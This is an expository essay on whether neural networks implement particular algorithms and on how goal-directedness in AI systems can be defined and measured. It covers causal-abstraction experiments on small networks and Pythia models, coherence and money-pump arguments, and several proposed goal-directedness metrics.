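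Both rows of the table have the same network and the same codes for the real bills. The two readings differ only in where the map sends the hybrids, and we choose that by consulting the algorithm we hoped to find. Sutter and colleagues describe the construction as a form of extreme overfitting, since it requires perfect information about the network's structure and the activations that the swaps change.

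The map also resembles the system that Chalmers could dismiss as too large to exist, in which every part had to record the whole previous state. Each number the map produces identifies the entire input, but this takes no extra room because a real number has infinitely many digits. Actual computers store only a few digits of each activation, so the theorem leaves open whether anyone could find such a map for an actual network.

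The fifth assumption is needed because an alignment map cannot change the network's output when we swap nothing. Recoding the activations and then undoing the recoding restores the original activations, so the network gives its usual answer. If that answer is wrong, no map can make the network agree with an algorithm that solves the task. Tests that always include a swap don't reveal this problem, so a network can score well in the experiments without being able to do the task.

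### Experiments on small networks

Sutter and colleagues then tested whether a computer could learn such maps from examples. They used distributed alignment search, a method from Atticus Geiger and colleagues that leaves the network unchanged and adjusts the alignment map step by step so that the network's output after a swap agrees more often with the algorithm's. They measured accuracy on swaps not used in training.

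They compared three kinds of map. Using the identity map means looking for variables in individual neurons, because it leaves the activations unchanged. The linear map can rotate or reflect the space of activations but not bend it. The non-linear map is a kind of neural network that is easy to run backwards, and it can bend the space more if it has more or wider layers.

The main task, hierarchical equality, uses four objects, each of which is a list of four numbers. The correct answer is "true" if the first two objects match and the last two match, or if neither pair matches. A small network with three hidden layers of 16 neurons learned to do this with over 99 per cent accuracy. The researchers tested it against three algorithms:

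- "Both equality relations" works out whether each pair matches, and then compares the two results.
- "Left equality relation" works out whether the first pair matches, and does everything else in a single step.
- "Identity of first argument" merely copies the first object into an inner variable, and then does everything in a single step.

The identity map generally did worst. With linear maps, the two algorithms based on equality scored well in the early layers and much lower in the third, as Geiger and colleagues had found. With non-linear maps, the scores were close to perfect in every layer. This removed the apparent evidence that the network works out the equalities early and then discards them or stores them in another form.

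An untrained network with random weights scored over 80 per cent for "both equality relations" with the most powerful map, in the best of five runs. Guessing would score about 50 per cent. As training went on, simpler and simpler maps were enough to reach a high score.

"Identity of first argument" stayed at about 50 per cent with all three kinds of map, although the theorem seems to imply that a perfect map exists. Sutter and colleagues checked whether the network had lost the information about the first object, which would violate the second assumption. They ran 1.28 million inputs through it, ten times with different random samples, and never found two with the same activations. However, inputs with the same pattern of matches had activations that were extremely close together. In the third layer, the closest such inputs were about 0.0003 apart, compared with 0.015 for inputs with different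 patterns. The information about the first object was still there, but a map would have had to magnify tiny differences to use it.

Their non-linear map was apparently not powerful enough. It fitted at most 55 per cent of the 1.28 million examples it was trained on, but over 99 per cent when they trained it on only 1,000. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which guarantees that a perfect map exists but not that a map of any particular size can represent it. It also doesn't show that the network fails to copy its first input, since a larger map might have succeeded.

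In most of these experiments nobody knew which algorithm the network really used, but another task made it possible to check. Let p, q and r each be a statement that two objects match. The formula "(p and q) or (q and r)" is equivalent to "q and (p or r)", and each version suggests a different algorithm with different inner variables. The researchers trained one network to store the variables of the first version in its second layer, and another to store those of the second version.

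| Network trained to use | Map | Score for the algorithm it was trained on | Score for the other algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| (p and q) or (q and r) | identity or linear | about 100% | about 75% |
| (p and q) or (q and r) | non-linear | near-perfect | near-perfect |
| q and (p or r) | identity or linear | about 100% | about 65% |
| q and (p or r) | non-linear | about 100% | about 100% |

This is better evidence than the score on the random network, because here one algorithm was right and the other was wrong. The simpler maps distinguished the two, but the non-linear map did not. Linear maps can still mislead in other cases.

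### Experiments on language models

The second set of experiments used Pythia, a family of language models whose developers published copies saved at many points during training. Sutter and colleagues chose four sizes that are tiny by present standards, with 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters. The task was to identify an indirect object. For example, after "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", the model should continue with "Juana".

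They tested one algorithm, which has a single inner variable that records whether the giver is the person named first or second. The algorithm answers with the other person's name. To test whether the model implements this algorithm, they took the variable's value from a sentence in which the first person is the giver and inserted it into the sentence about Juana and Kristi. The model should then answer "Kristi".

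Only the two larger models learned the task, but models of all four sizes scored perfectly under a non-linear map when their weights were random. After full training, the two smaller models scored somewhat lower than they had with random weights. The researchers suggest that the activations of such small models become bunched together late in training, which would make the information harder for the map to extract.

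The researchers followed the largest model through its training. It began to master the task only after about 3,000 steps, but an eight-layer map scored almost perfectly from the beginning. A four-layer map did nearly as well, apart from a dip at around step 1,000. Maps with one or two layers scored perfectly only later. Linear maps came close only by the end, and their scores rose roughly in line with the model's ability. When the researchers repeated the main comparison on five other training runs of the same model, most gave similar results. In one run the model never learned the task, and in another they could not find a good map, perhaps because they had not tuned the search.

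The map was trained on a million examples of swaps and could apparently learn the task itself, using the model as little more than a store of information about the sentence. Its success therefore doesn't show that a model with random weights identifies indirect objects, and the map's complexity has to be counted as part of the explanation's complexity. Even linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model did on the original task, so they may have learned some of it too.

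The test sentences in these experiments were new but reused names from the training sentences. When Sutter and colleagues trained the maps on one set of names and tested them on another, even the complex maps failed on the largest model with random weights. On the fully trained model, the non-linear map was still perfect and the linear map still scored fairly high. Testing on new names thus distinguished a model that could do the task from one that could not, which the ordinary score had failed to do. It would not necessarily distinguish between two algorithms that a trained model might be using. If the model meets all five assumptions, the theorem guarantees that each algorithm has a perfect map that works for every name, although a search that uses only some of the names may never find it.

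## The view that goals must be about outcomes

Every behaviour maximises some utility function only because a utility function may score anything, including the system's own actions. One response is that a function that scores the system's own actions is not a goal. On this view, having a goal means caring how the world turns out, so a utility function counts as a goal only if it scores only states of the world, not what the agent does or how the world reached those states. Shah's twitching robot then has no goal, because the function that fits it gives points only for twitches.

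John Wentworth and David Lorell (2024), in *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*, compare goals to electric charges. For any electric field, some arrangement of charges would produce it, but the possible fields are much more limited in a region without charges. Similarly, any behaviour fits some goal if goals can score each action as it happens, but behaviour is restricted if the agent acts now for the sake of a later state.

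The two-room machine shows how much this excludes. Let the reward for each step depend only on the room where the step ends, *a* for room A and *b* for room B. Suppose "always stay" is optimal from both rooms. A machine that starts in A earns *a* at every step, but it could earn *b* at every step by moving to B and staying there, so *a* is at least *b*. The same argument from B shows that *b* is at least *a*, so the two rewards must be equal. They must also be equal if "always switch" is optimal from both rooms. From A, switching earns *b*, *a*, *b*, *a* and so on, while staying would earn *a* every time, so *b* is at least *a*. Starting from B gives the reverse.

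The table shows the totals when *a* is 1, *b* is 0 and γ is 0.9.

| Policy | Total from A | Total from B |
|---|---|---|
| Always stay | 10 | 0 |
| Always switch | 4.7 | 5.3 |
| Settle in A | 10 | 10 |
| Settle in B | 0 | 0 |

So if we know that the machine maximises its reward and that the reward differs between the rooms, we can rule out two of the four policies before it moves. We need the second condition because all four policies are optimal if the rooms are worth the same. We also have to consider both starting points, since "always stay" does as well as "settle in A" when the machine starts in A.

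The reward is even unique here, apart from its units. Every reward with *a* above *b* makes "settle in A" optimal, and with only two rooms these rewards differ only in scale and zero point. With a third room, the reward would no longer be unique, because we couldn't tell from a machine that heads for A from everywhere whether B or C has the higher reward.

Wentworth and Lorell prove a general version for an agent that cares only about the state at some final time. Suppose that at the same moment the agent would go to X from one state and to Y from another, although it could have gone to either from both. If its policy is optimal, the final states it reaches from X and Y must be equally valuable to it. Such equalities can form a chain. If the chain links all the final states, the policy is optimal only for an agent that is indifferent between them. Only policies with such a chain have this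 property. The proof assumes that nothing is random and that the agent can see the whole state. Wentworth and Lorell say that uncertainty about the current state would invalidate it.

One reader of *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* objected that it begs the question, because it starts with values on outcomes when the usual aim is to derive those values from preferences. The theorem shows that restricting goals to outcomes excludes something, but it gives no reason to think that any particular system meets this restriction.

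### Goals that the restriction excludes

A night watchman who patrols two rooms also follows the policy "always switch". The patrol has an obvious purpose, but under any reward that depends only on which room the watchman is in, he would do at least as well by settling in one of them.

Richard Ngo (2019), in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept*, gives more ambitious examples. An author may want to write a book that at least one person reads every year for the next thousand years. The state of the world at any one moment doesn't determine whether the author has succeeded, because the records of earlier readers may be lost or false by then. A musician may want to play a whole song, not just the last note with a false memory of playing the rest. Ngo adds that people who follow moral rules or try to act virtuously also seem to care about more than the state of the world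 at one moment.

Discounted rewards on states can fail to represent someone's preferences even when they care only about which path to walk along. In *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), a walker follows a cliff forever on one of three parallel paths. Staying on the low path is worth 100, the middle path 0 and the high path 50. The walker can jump down a level at any time but can't climb back. The values assigned to these routes and to routes that include jumps can look reasonable together, yet match no fixed reward on the three paths.

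A defender of the outcome view can relax it to let a goal concern several moments or a long stretch of the future. The book and the song then qualify, and so does a robot that wants to be twitching a century from now. The relaxed view still excludes an agent whose preferences about its immediate actions outweigh its preferences about everything those actions lead to.

### How finely to describe an outcome

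We can make the watchman's patrolling optimal by describing the state in more detail. If the state includes the time since each room's last inspection, the reward can fall the longer a room goes unvisited. This seems reasonable, since a watchman is supposed to worry about neglected rooms. But if the state includes the full list of rooms visited so far, the machine never returns to the same state, and for any policy there is a reward on states that makes it optimal.

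Real agents never return to exactly the same state either. Ngo considers a traveller who pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley and $50 to get back to San Francisco. The traveller comes home slightly older and with memories of the trip, so the final state is a new one and the $150 was not necessarily wasted. Ngo notes that we normally ignore such differences, but no theorem requires an agent to do so. An agent could care enormously about the exact pattern of static on a television. Ngo later lost confidence in the definitions used in his article, but not in its broad argument.

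Philosophers had already discussed this problem about human choices. John Broome's example is Maurice, who would rather visit Rome than climb in the Alps, because climbing frightens him, and would rather stay at home than visit Rome, because sightseeing bores him. But he would rather climb in the Alps than stay at home, because turning down the climb to stay at home would be cowardly. His preferences are circular unless "staying at home" and "staying at home after turning down the Alps" are different outcomes. A trader whose trades go in a circle can similarly distinguish "an apple" from "an apple got in exchange for a cherry". The philosopher James Dreier warned that describing outcomes this finely raises a deeper problem, because the conditions on rational preference may then rule out nothing.

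Johan Gustafsson has to address this threat in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) because he wants to show that circular preferences are irrational. His example is a professor in 1955 who holds contract A, a full professorship at $5,000. Contract B is an associate professorship at $5,500, and C is an assistant professorship at $6,000. The professor prefers A to B and B to C because each step up in rank lowers the salary only slightly, but prefers C to A because the difference in pay is large. A dean who charges $20 per exchange can move the professor from A to C to B and back to A, making $60.

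A professor who knew the dean's plans could refuse to go along with them, but Gustafsson has a version that works even then. Suppose the dean announces three offers in advance, and accepting any of them ends the process:

1. Pay $20 and keep A.
2. Exchange A for B.
3. Exchange A for C.

The professor works backwards. At the third offer, C would be better than A, so refusing the second offer means ending up with C. Since B is better than C, the professor would accept the second offer. Refusing the first offer therefore means ending up with B, and A is better than B even at a cost of $20. So the professor pays $20 for A, which they could have had for free by refusing all three offers.

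The professor could avoid paying the $20 by preferring B to "A for $20 when I could have kept it for nothing". Gustafsson replies that without some limit on such descriptions, any sequence of choices would count as rational. He limits them by treating two outcomes as the same if and only if rationality requires indifference between them. Broome similarly distinguishes outcomes only when they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other.

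These principles give the conditions content again, but only if we judge what it is reasonable to care about. We can make that judgement about a professor, and perhaps about Maurice, but it is less clear who should make it about an AI system, or on what grounds.

### Coherence arguments

Even if we agree on how to describe outcomes, we still need a reason to expect AI systems to care about them. Coherence arguments, such as the one about very capable AI that Shah criticised, are meant to provide that reason. They rest on the claim that an agent that does not maximise expected utility will sometimes follow a dominated strategy, one that leaves it worse off in some way it cares about and better off in no way.

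The philosopher Elliott Thornley denies this claim in *There Are No Coherence Theorems*. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem links utility to four conditions on preferences and does not concern dominated strategies. Other well-known results show how an agent can lose money through inconsistent bets, but they restrict the agent's beliefs, not its preferences. The complete class theorem does concern dominated strategies, but it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive.

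Thornley doubts the completeness condition. Suppose someone can't choose between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. If the two were exactly equal in value to them, adding a dollar to the egg would make them prefer the egg. If they still can't choose, they have a gap in their preferences, and no utility function represents those preferences.

Such a person seems easy to exploit. They might exchange the egg for the album, and then the album for the egg minus a dollar, since neither exchange goes against a preference. Thornley's answer is a policy of never choosing an option worse than one already turned down. Someone who follows it will keep the album at the second step, because the egg minus a dollar is worse than the egg they gave up at the first. They avoid the loss without having a utility function over eggs, albums and dollars.

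One commenter replied that the title is plainly wrong, because the theorems are real and do concern coherence, and that completeness is a reasonable assumption. Another critic suspected that the policy was either a patch that would fail in some unusual case or coherence under another name. The objection to the title's wording is fair but doesn't affect the main argument. The suspicion that the policy is coherence under another name is stronger, because the policy depends on the agent's past choices, and a utility function can represent it if those choices count as part of the outcome. But then the fact that an agent avoids losses is no reason to think it cares only about the objects it ends up with, as the outcome view requires.

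Eliezer Yudkowsky, who helped originate the argument about AI, defends it on practical grounds. Training usually grades an AI system on later results. A strategy that spends resources going round in circles gets worse results than one that does not, so training selects against it. Evolution has done something similar to animals, which mostly behave as if they had ranked their desires. Yudkowsky considers Shah's objection irrelevant because an agent that wants to go round in circles could be possible without training being likely to produce one.

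The researcher Steven Byrnes answered that this argument has two parts, first that AI systems will care about outcomes, and second that a capable system that cares about outcomes will be dangerous. Coherence arguments belong to the second part. Yudkowsky's remarks about training support the first, and Byrnes accepts that they may be correct, particularly since developers already train models on long tasks whose results a program can check. But these remarks are predictions about what developers will do and what training will produce, and no theorem about preferences implies them.

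Byrnes illustrates the gap with unruly teenagers playing a stock-market game. If they care more about pushing prices to funny numbers than about finishing with the most pretend money, they will leave easy profits untaken. A critic pointed out that these players would soon run out of money, so players who wanted profits would dominate the market. Byrnes could agree, because which players dominate depends on what the market rewards and who else is playing.

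I think it helps to apply Yudkowsky's argument to the two rooms.

Suppose training rewards the machine for ending each run in A. If runs start in both rooms, only "settle in A" succeeds every time. If they all start in A, "always stay" does just as well, and training doesn't distinguish a machine with the goal of being in A from one that never moves. Rewarding outcomes therefore favours policies that pursue those outcomes, but only in the situations that training covers.

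### A force towards goals

In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Katja Grace (2021) argues that Shah's objection proves less than it seems to. A consideration can matter by making some behaviour more likely, even if it makes no behaviour impossible. A system whose behaviour looks coherent from outside may also still have internal conflicts.

Grace imagines a bot that offers to buy its owner a gym membership for $5 a week. It then upgrades to one with morning classes for $7, and finally accepts $1 off for using the gym only in the evenings. It is now paying $6 for something worse than the original $5 membership. This sequence is optimal under some utility function. But if the bot has separate drives to get good memberships and to save money, and weighs them differently each time, it has a reason to change. Grace expects such a system to end up with steadier versions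 of its original drives rather than a preference for that exact sequence of purchases. With steadier drives, it would waste less effort and so pursue its goals more effectively.

It is unclear how strong this force is. Grace's *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (AI Impacts, 2021) lists what a system needs to make itself consistent. It must be able to detect the inconsistency, stand to lose enough to make fixing it a priority, take the loss as a reason to become consistent, and be able to change its own preferences. Humans are still inconsistent after hundreds of thousands of years.

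In a comment on Grace's article, Ngo objected that nobody knows what it means for a real system to have the inner preferences the argument requires. When Grace tries to define them, she ends up describing a tendency to favour certain outcomes across many circumstances, which is a fact about behaviour. Ngo compares utility to health points in computer games, where characters die when their points reach zero. One could prove theorems about health points, and real people do die of too much damage, but a surgeon would learn nothing about livers by trying to build an artificial one with the most health points. Daniel Kokotajlo, another researcher, replied that a theorem showing doctors how to use health points to decide whom to treat first would be a great advance. Ngo agreed that it might help with that decision, but not with designing a liver.

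Shah's reply to Grace narrowed the dispute. They agreed to distinguish weak goals, where some drive sometimes influences a system's choices, from strong goals, where the system pursues outcomes consistently and effectively. Shah accepts that a system with weak goals has reason to develop strong ones, though nobody knows how much pressure this creates. He doubts the earlier step, from being intelligent to having even weak goals. Coherence arguments don't support that step, because a system that doesn't care about anything loses nothing by being incoherent.

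### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

If goals come in degrees, measuring them would be useful. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) starts from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that we may ascribe goals to a system to the extent that doing so helps us predict it. Its measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness, scores how much ascribing a goal improves our predictions over random guessing.

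To calculate it for a given utility function, we first consider every average utility that an agent could achieve. For each one, we take the most random policy that achieves it, so that we assume nothing about the agent beyond its level of success. This gives a range of model policies, from perfect pursuit of the goal through pure chance to perfect avoidance. We then find the model policy *q* that best predicts what the system actually does. For a single decision with *n* options, the score is the average, over the system's actual behaviour, of

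log *q*(action | situation) − log(1/*n*).

For several decisions, we add up the terms.

MacDermott and colleagues describe a mouse with cheese to its left or right, with equal probability. The mouse moves towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time. The best model policy does the same, so its average log probability is 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2, or about −0.50. Random guessing gives log 0.5, or about −0.69. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for two options.

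A mouse that always ran away from the cheese would also score 0.69, because "it avoids cheese" predicts its behaviour perfectly. MacDermott and colleagues mention that a minus sign could mark such cases. Doubling the utility of cheese doesn't change the score, which depends only on the mouse's level of success.

If we don't know the goal, we can choose some target variables and take the highest score across all utility functions of those variables. The choice of variables determines whether the measure excludes anything. The scores below are for the two-room machine, assuming it is equally likely to start in either room and makes one move.

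| Policy | Target: the room where it ends | Targets: the rooms where it starts and ends |
|---|---|---|
| Always stay | 0 | 0.69 |
| Always switch | 0 | 0.69 |
| Settle in A | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Settle in B | 0.69 | 0.69 |

In the first column, a utility function can only favour A, favour B or be neutral, so it predicts the same chance of ending in A from either room. "Always stay" ends in A from one room and in B from the other, so no such prediction does better than a coin toss. In the second column, a utility function can favour "started in A, ended in A" and "started in B, ended in B", which amounts to rewarding the machine for staying. This recreates the indicator reward even though no action is among the targets, because the starting and ending rooms together show which action the machine took.

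MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that every deterministic policy gets the maximum score if its own actions are the target and the utility functions are flexible enough, so they see little point in measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it produces. But they also observe that when an agent follows instructions, the targets must include the instruction for its goal-directedness to show fully. So besides leaving out the actions, we have to check that they can't be inferred from the remaining variables.

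They tested the measure in CliffWorld, a 4 by 10 grid. The agent starts in the top left corner and tries to reach the top right without entering the cliff squares between them, while a wind sometimes blows it upwards. It gains 10 points for reaching the top right corner, loses 10 for entering a cliff square, and loses 1 for entering any other square.

In the first experiment, the agent followed the best policy but acted at random between 10 and 90 per cent of the time. The more randomly it acted, the lower its score, both for the true reward and for the best reward that a small neural network could find. In the second, the agent always acted optimally, but the goal grew from one square to as many as four. Its score for the true reward fell, because success at an easier task is weaker evidence that the agent is pursuing the goal. Its score for the best-fitting reward stayed high, because the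 agent went to the nearest goal squares and so looked like an agent pursuing only those.

The measure therefore worked as intended on policies whose goals its designers already knew. The second experiment also shows that the goal that best fits a policy's behaviour is not always the one that produced it.

### Cheese, stones and black holes

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) offer several counterexamples in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*. In the first, the mouse's grid contains no cheese. Every strategy is then equally good at getting cheese, so a mouse that wanders at random is indistinguishable from one that is trying its best. They conclude that, under the definition, any agent is goal-directed towards anything it cannot influence.

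MacDermott and colleagues prove the opposite, that an agent scores zero for any utility function it cannot affect. Rajcic and Søgaard concede this in a footnote, but reply that zero is also the highest possible score here, so all behaviours are equally goal-directed towards the cheese. The behaviours do score equally, but a score of zero means that attributing the goal to the agent predicts its behaviour no better than guessing.

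The second example replaces the mouse with a stone that craves cheese but can't move, and Rajcic and Søgaard accept that the same theorem may deal with it. The third replaces the cheese with a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. They argue that the verdict now depends on whether we say the mouse affects its utility, since it does make a choice. But if both directions lead to the same utility, the score is again zero whichever we say, because the most random policy that achieves that utility is to choose by tossing a coin.

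Rajcic and Søgaard's example with two mice is harder. Each mouse can see the other's decision before making its own, which creates a loop in the causal diagram, and the measure requires a diagram without loops. The example is also inconsistent, because Rajcic and Søgaard say that the mice decide simultaneously, so neither could see the other's decision first. We can still calculate a score for the first mouse by treating the second mouse's policy as a fixed part of the first one's surroundings, but that score may change if the second mouse behaves differently. Other methods model both mice at once, but the computation they require grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

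The most serious objection is that tests of behavior can't fully determine how specific a goal is. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just an end to its hunger. On the original grid, all of these goals predict the same movements, so they get the same score. New tests, such as swapping the cheese for a different piece or feeding the mouse first, can distinguish some of them. But for any finite set of tests, there will be more detailed goals that predict the same behavior in every test.

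MacDermott and colleagues prove a precise version of this difficulty. If a decision can affect a later outcome only through some intermediate state, the agent's goal-directedness score is at least as high for the intermediate state as for the outcome. For example, a mouse that wants to eat the cheese scores at least as high for reaching the cheese's square as for eating the cheese. They see this as an advantage, because signs of a goal for next week will already be visible tomorrow. But it also means that we cannot tell from a high score which of the two the mouse wants.

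## The view that the simplest description is the right one

Suppose a system can be in any of 20 states and has four possible actions in each. Listing its action in each state takes two bits per state, or 40 bits in all. If "it goes to the door by the quickest route" specifies the same 20 actions in far fewer bits, it captures a pattern that the list doesn't state. On the simplicity view, ascribing a goal to a system has content when the goal takes less space to describe than a list of what the system does. The goal need not be about outcomes. The night watchman can have the goal of patrolling his two rooms, because "keep switching rooms" is a short description no matter how long he patrols.

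The description length of an object, also called its Kolmogorov complexity, is the number of bits in the shortest computer program that outputs it. This length depends on the programming language, so we must choose the language before we look at the system.

Limiting the length of a reward's description can exclude most policies if the planner is fixed. With 20 states and four actions, there are 4²⁰ = 2⁴⁰ policies, or about a trillion. There are only 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2²⁰ = 2²¹ − 1 binary strings of at most 20 bits, so fewer than 2²¹ rewards have descriptions that short. Suppose the planner always maximises its reward and breaks ties by choosing the best action that comes first alphabetically. Each reward then leads to exactly one policy, so the share of policies that are optimal for a reward of at most 20 bits is less than 2²¹/2⁴⁰, or about two in a million. Lowering the limit by one bit halves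 this bound.

The zero reward is very short, but with the tie-break rule it fits only one policy instead of a trillion. An indicator reward still exists for every policy, but for a typical policy it takes about 40 bits, because anyone who has the reward can read the policy off it. (The two-room machine is too small to show any of this. Its policies take only two bits each to list, which leaves no room for a shorter goal.)

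A short reward is not enough, however, because a system that takes the same action in every state has a very short indicator reward but may just be jammed. It is fairer to compare the length of the goal with that of the shortest mechanical description of the system. A program that contains the goal, a planner and a map of the environment can calculate the policy, so it is also a mechanical description. The shortest mechanical description is therefore longer than the goal by at most a fixed amount, roughly the length of the planner and the map.

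### Goals against mechanisms

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) make the comparison mathematically in *Agents and Devices*. They describe a system as a device by how it responds to its inputs, and as an agent by what it is trying to achieve. Every system fits both descriptions, so they ask which predicts it better. Following Dennett, they treat a falling stone as a device, because "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain why its path is a parabola. A thermostat is a borderline case, since "heat when it is too cold" and "keep the room at this temperature" are about equally simple. The network that chose moves for the Go program AlphaGo is easier to describe as an agent, because "it wants to win" replaces a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers.

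The method starts with even odds that a system is an agent or a device. It averages the probability of the observed actions over all the agents under consideration, does the same for the devices, and updates the odds by Bayes' rule. In the general version, a description of ℓ bits gets a weight of 2^−ℓ in the average, so each extra bit halves the weight. The method penalises flexibility even without these weights. A class of descriptions that could fit almost any behaviour must divide its probability among many behaviours, so it assigns less to the observed one than a class that fits only a few behaviours, including that one.

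Orseau and colleagues tested this on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device reacts only to its last action and the kind of cell ahead, which still allows more than 10¹⁴ fixed sets of reactions. An agent takes the shortest route to one of the balloons, with some chance of a wrong move at each step. The scores below are negative natural logarithms of probabilities, so lower is better. A difference of 7 means the actions are about 1,100 times as probable under one model as under the other.

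| What the triangle did | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Went straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Reached a balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Turned whenever it faced a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Headed for one balloon, then for another | 64.5 | 30.3 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |

The slow route still favours the agent model, because that balloon was hard to reach and a simple set of reactions would be unlikely to get there. The triangle that headed for two balloons counted as an agent only because the agent model allowed its goal to change. With a single fixed goal, the agent model scored 92.1, worse than the device model.

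Neither model explains the random triangle, since guessing among four actions for 100 steps scores 100 × ln 4, or 138.6, which beats both. The method still gave the device model a probability of 92 per cent because it has no option for "neither". The results also depend on which goals are on the list. Orseau and colleagues admit that the triangle that turned at walls could be said to want to avoid them, but all four goals in the test were balloons, so avoiding walls was not an option.

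The devices in these tests couldn't plan. If every program counts as a possible device, some devices contain a planner, and a description in terms of a goal can then beat the best device description by no more than the fixed amount. Orseau and colleagues suggest penalising programs for computing time as well as length. But the penalty wouldn't apply to the agent model's planning, so it could make everything look like an agent. To compensate, they propose counting each bit of the goal twice, an adjustment made by hand.

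### Measuring agency by length

Vanessa Kosoy (2023), in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, proposes a measure that also depends on length but gives a number of bits instead of a probability. In the form in which Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, write it out, the score of a policy π is the largest value, over all choices of u and M, of

min K(π′) − K(u, M).

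K is description length, u is a utility function, and M is a universal computer that determines the agent's prior. The minimum is over every policy π′ that achieves at least as much expected utility as π. A policy π therefore scores highly if some goal takes few bits to state but only long programs achieve it as well as π does.

This deals with both trivial utility functions. If u rewards exactly what π does, then u and the shortest program that matches π's performance are both about as long as π, so the difference between their lengths is close to zero. If u is zero everywhere, every program does equally well, so the shortest such program and u are both very short, and the difference is again close to zero.

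In a known environment, a short program could try every plan, so no policy could score highly. Kosoy's agents don't know their environment and have to weigh every computable possibility, which no program can do perfectly. Programs must get longer and longer to come closer to the ideal, so scores have no upper limit. The ideal agent, which Marcus Hutter named AIXI, has an infinite score. A program's score is at most about its length, and Kosoy interprets the score as the number of bits in the policy's description that contribute to its agency. A random policy also takes many bits to describe, but Kosoy conjectures that nearly all such policies score low.

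Kosoy also conjectured that an ideal agent's policy determines its utility function, up to minor differences, but agreed that this was false as stated after a reader questioned it. If we reduce to zero the utility of everything that follows an action the agent never chooses, the utility function changes but the policy is still optimal. A high score can thus be good evidence that a policy has a goal without showing exactly which one.

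Nobody can compute Kosoy's measure exactly, and Xu and Rivera wanted one that is easier to estimate. They define a policy's goal-directedness as the probability of getting it by picking a reward at random and finding an optimal policy for it, divided by the probability of getting it by picking a policy at random. For the two-room machine, if the reward depends only on the room, half of all random rewards lead to "settle in A" and half to "settle in B". Picking a policy at random gives each of the four policies a probability of a quarter. So the two settling policies score 2, and "always stay" and "always switch" score 0. In another version, only some transitions earn a reward, and rewards on fewer transitions count as simpler.

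To estimate the ratio, Xu and Rivera train a classifier to guess how a given policy was produced. In random ten-state environments where the system could always stay put, the best clue was whether it stayed put. Optimal policies did so less often and passed through states with more exits. In less structured environments, however, they found the optimal policies for 10,000 random rewards, and no policy came up more than three times. Making the rewards sparser did not change this. In those environments, being optimal for a random reward seems to rule out very few policies.

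Their tests on a taxi game raise a different doubt, which is that the classifier may detect movement rather than goals. They randomly changed about half of the actions that left the taxi where it was in trained policies. To their surprise, the classifier rated the altered policies as more goal-directed than the originals, apparently because it had learned to detect movement, which often accompanies a goal. Another classifier used the activations of a small language model, LLaMA-2-7B, to identify whether fine-tuning had scored one, ten or all of the tokens in each text. It also worked on a set of maths problems it had not been trained on. This is evidence of how the model was trained, but only indirect evidence of whether it has goals.

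### The waterfall that plays chess

Putnam's rock seemed to implement any automaton as long as we could group its states as we liked. The simplicity view also answers this, but here the description to keep short is the map from the rock's states to the automaton's. If the map does all the computing, the rock contributes nothing. David Manheim points out in *Refuting Searle's wall, Putnam's rock, and Johnson's popcorn* that a list of whole numbers would do just as well as a rock. We can pair the first step of any computation with 1, the second with 2 and so on, but to write down the pairs we first have to run the computation somewhere else.

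Scott Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, discusses the claim that a waterfall can play chess. The laws of physics take each initial state of the waterfall to a different final state. If we label the initial states with chess positions and each final state with a good move for the position it came from, the waterfall turns positions into good moves. To use it in a game, we would have to encode the position as a state of the waterfall, let the water fall, and decode the result. Aaronson argues that any method of encoding and decoding would itself almost certainly have to solve the chess problem. He conjectures that for any chess program that consults a waterfall, there is an equally good program that doesn't and needs similar time and memory. A chess computer is different because someone can type in positions and read moves off the screen without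 knowing how to play.

Complexity theorists met a similar problem when they tried to define the hardest problems in P. P is the class of problems that a program can solve in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size. If a problem counts as hardest whenever a polynomial-time program with access to its answers could solve every other problem in P, then every problem in P is hardest, because the program could solve the others without those answers. The usual remedy is to give the program so little memory that it probably couldn't solve them on its own. Aaronson similarly argues that the claim that a waterfall plays chess has content only if the translation is possible with resources too limited to play chess.

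Restricting the translator's speed would not be enough. Šekrst and Skansi (2021) observe in *Is Complexity Important for Philosophy of Mind?* that a huge lookup table gives quick answers because it already contains the results of the computation. A fast translator could similarly contain a table with a good move for every position, so its length has to count as well.

Aaronson's argument assumes a reasonable way of writing down the waterfall's states, and a critic could say that this assumes the conclusion. We could write each state in a form that already includes the best move. Aaronson replies that every computational problem involves such a choice. Factoring is trivial if the numbers are given as products of primes, but then it is no longer the problem people are interested in. The reply is fair but leaves "reasonable" undefined.

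Another difficulty is that chess has a finite board. The theory concerns how difficulty grows with board size, and it shows that no polynomial-time program can play perfectly on boards of every size. Perfect play on the ordinary board takes a fixed number of steps, perhaps 10⁶⁰, and the theory doesn't strictly apply to a fixed number. Aaronson discusses this objection in connection with human knowledge and answers that conclusions about growth usually hold at practical sizes too. Description length is more convenient here because we can count the bits in a map for a board of any size.

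Some of Manheim's readers thought that the map was irrelevant. They argued that popcorn in a pan behaves the same way whether or not anyone writes a map, so if computation is enough for consciousness, the popcorn should be conscious without one. Manheim answered that the computation took place when someone made the map. Their objection may matter for consciousness, but it doesn't help us predict a system, since we can't make predictions with a map that we can write only after we know the answer. Another reader objected that excluding some interpretations doesn't tell us which of the others is right, and Manheim conceded that "refuting" was perhaps too strong a word.

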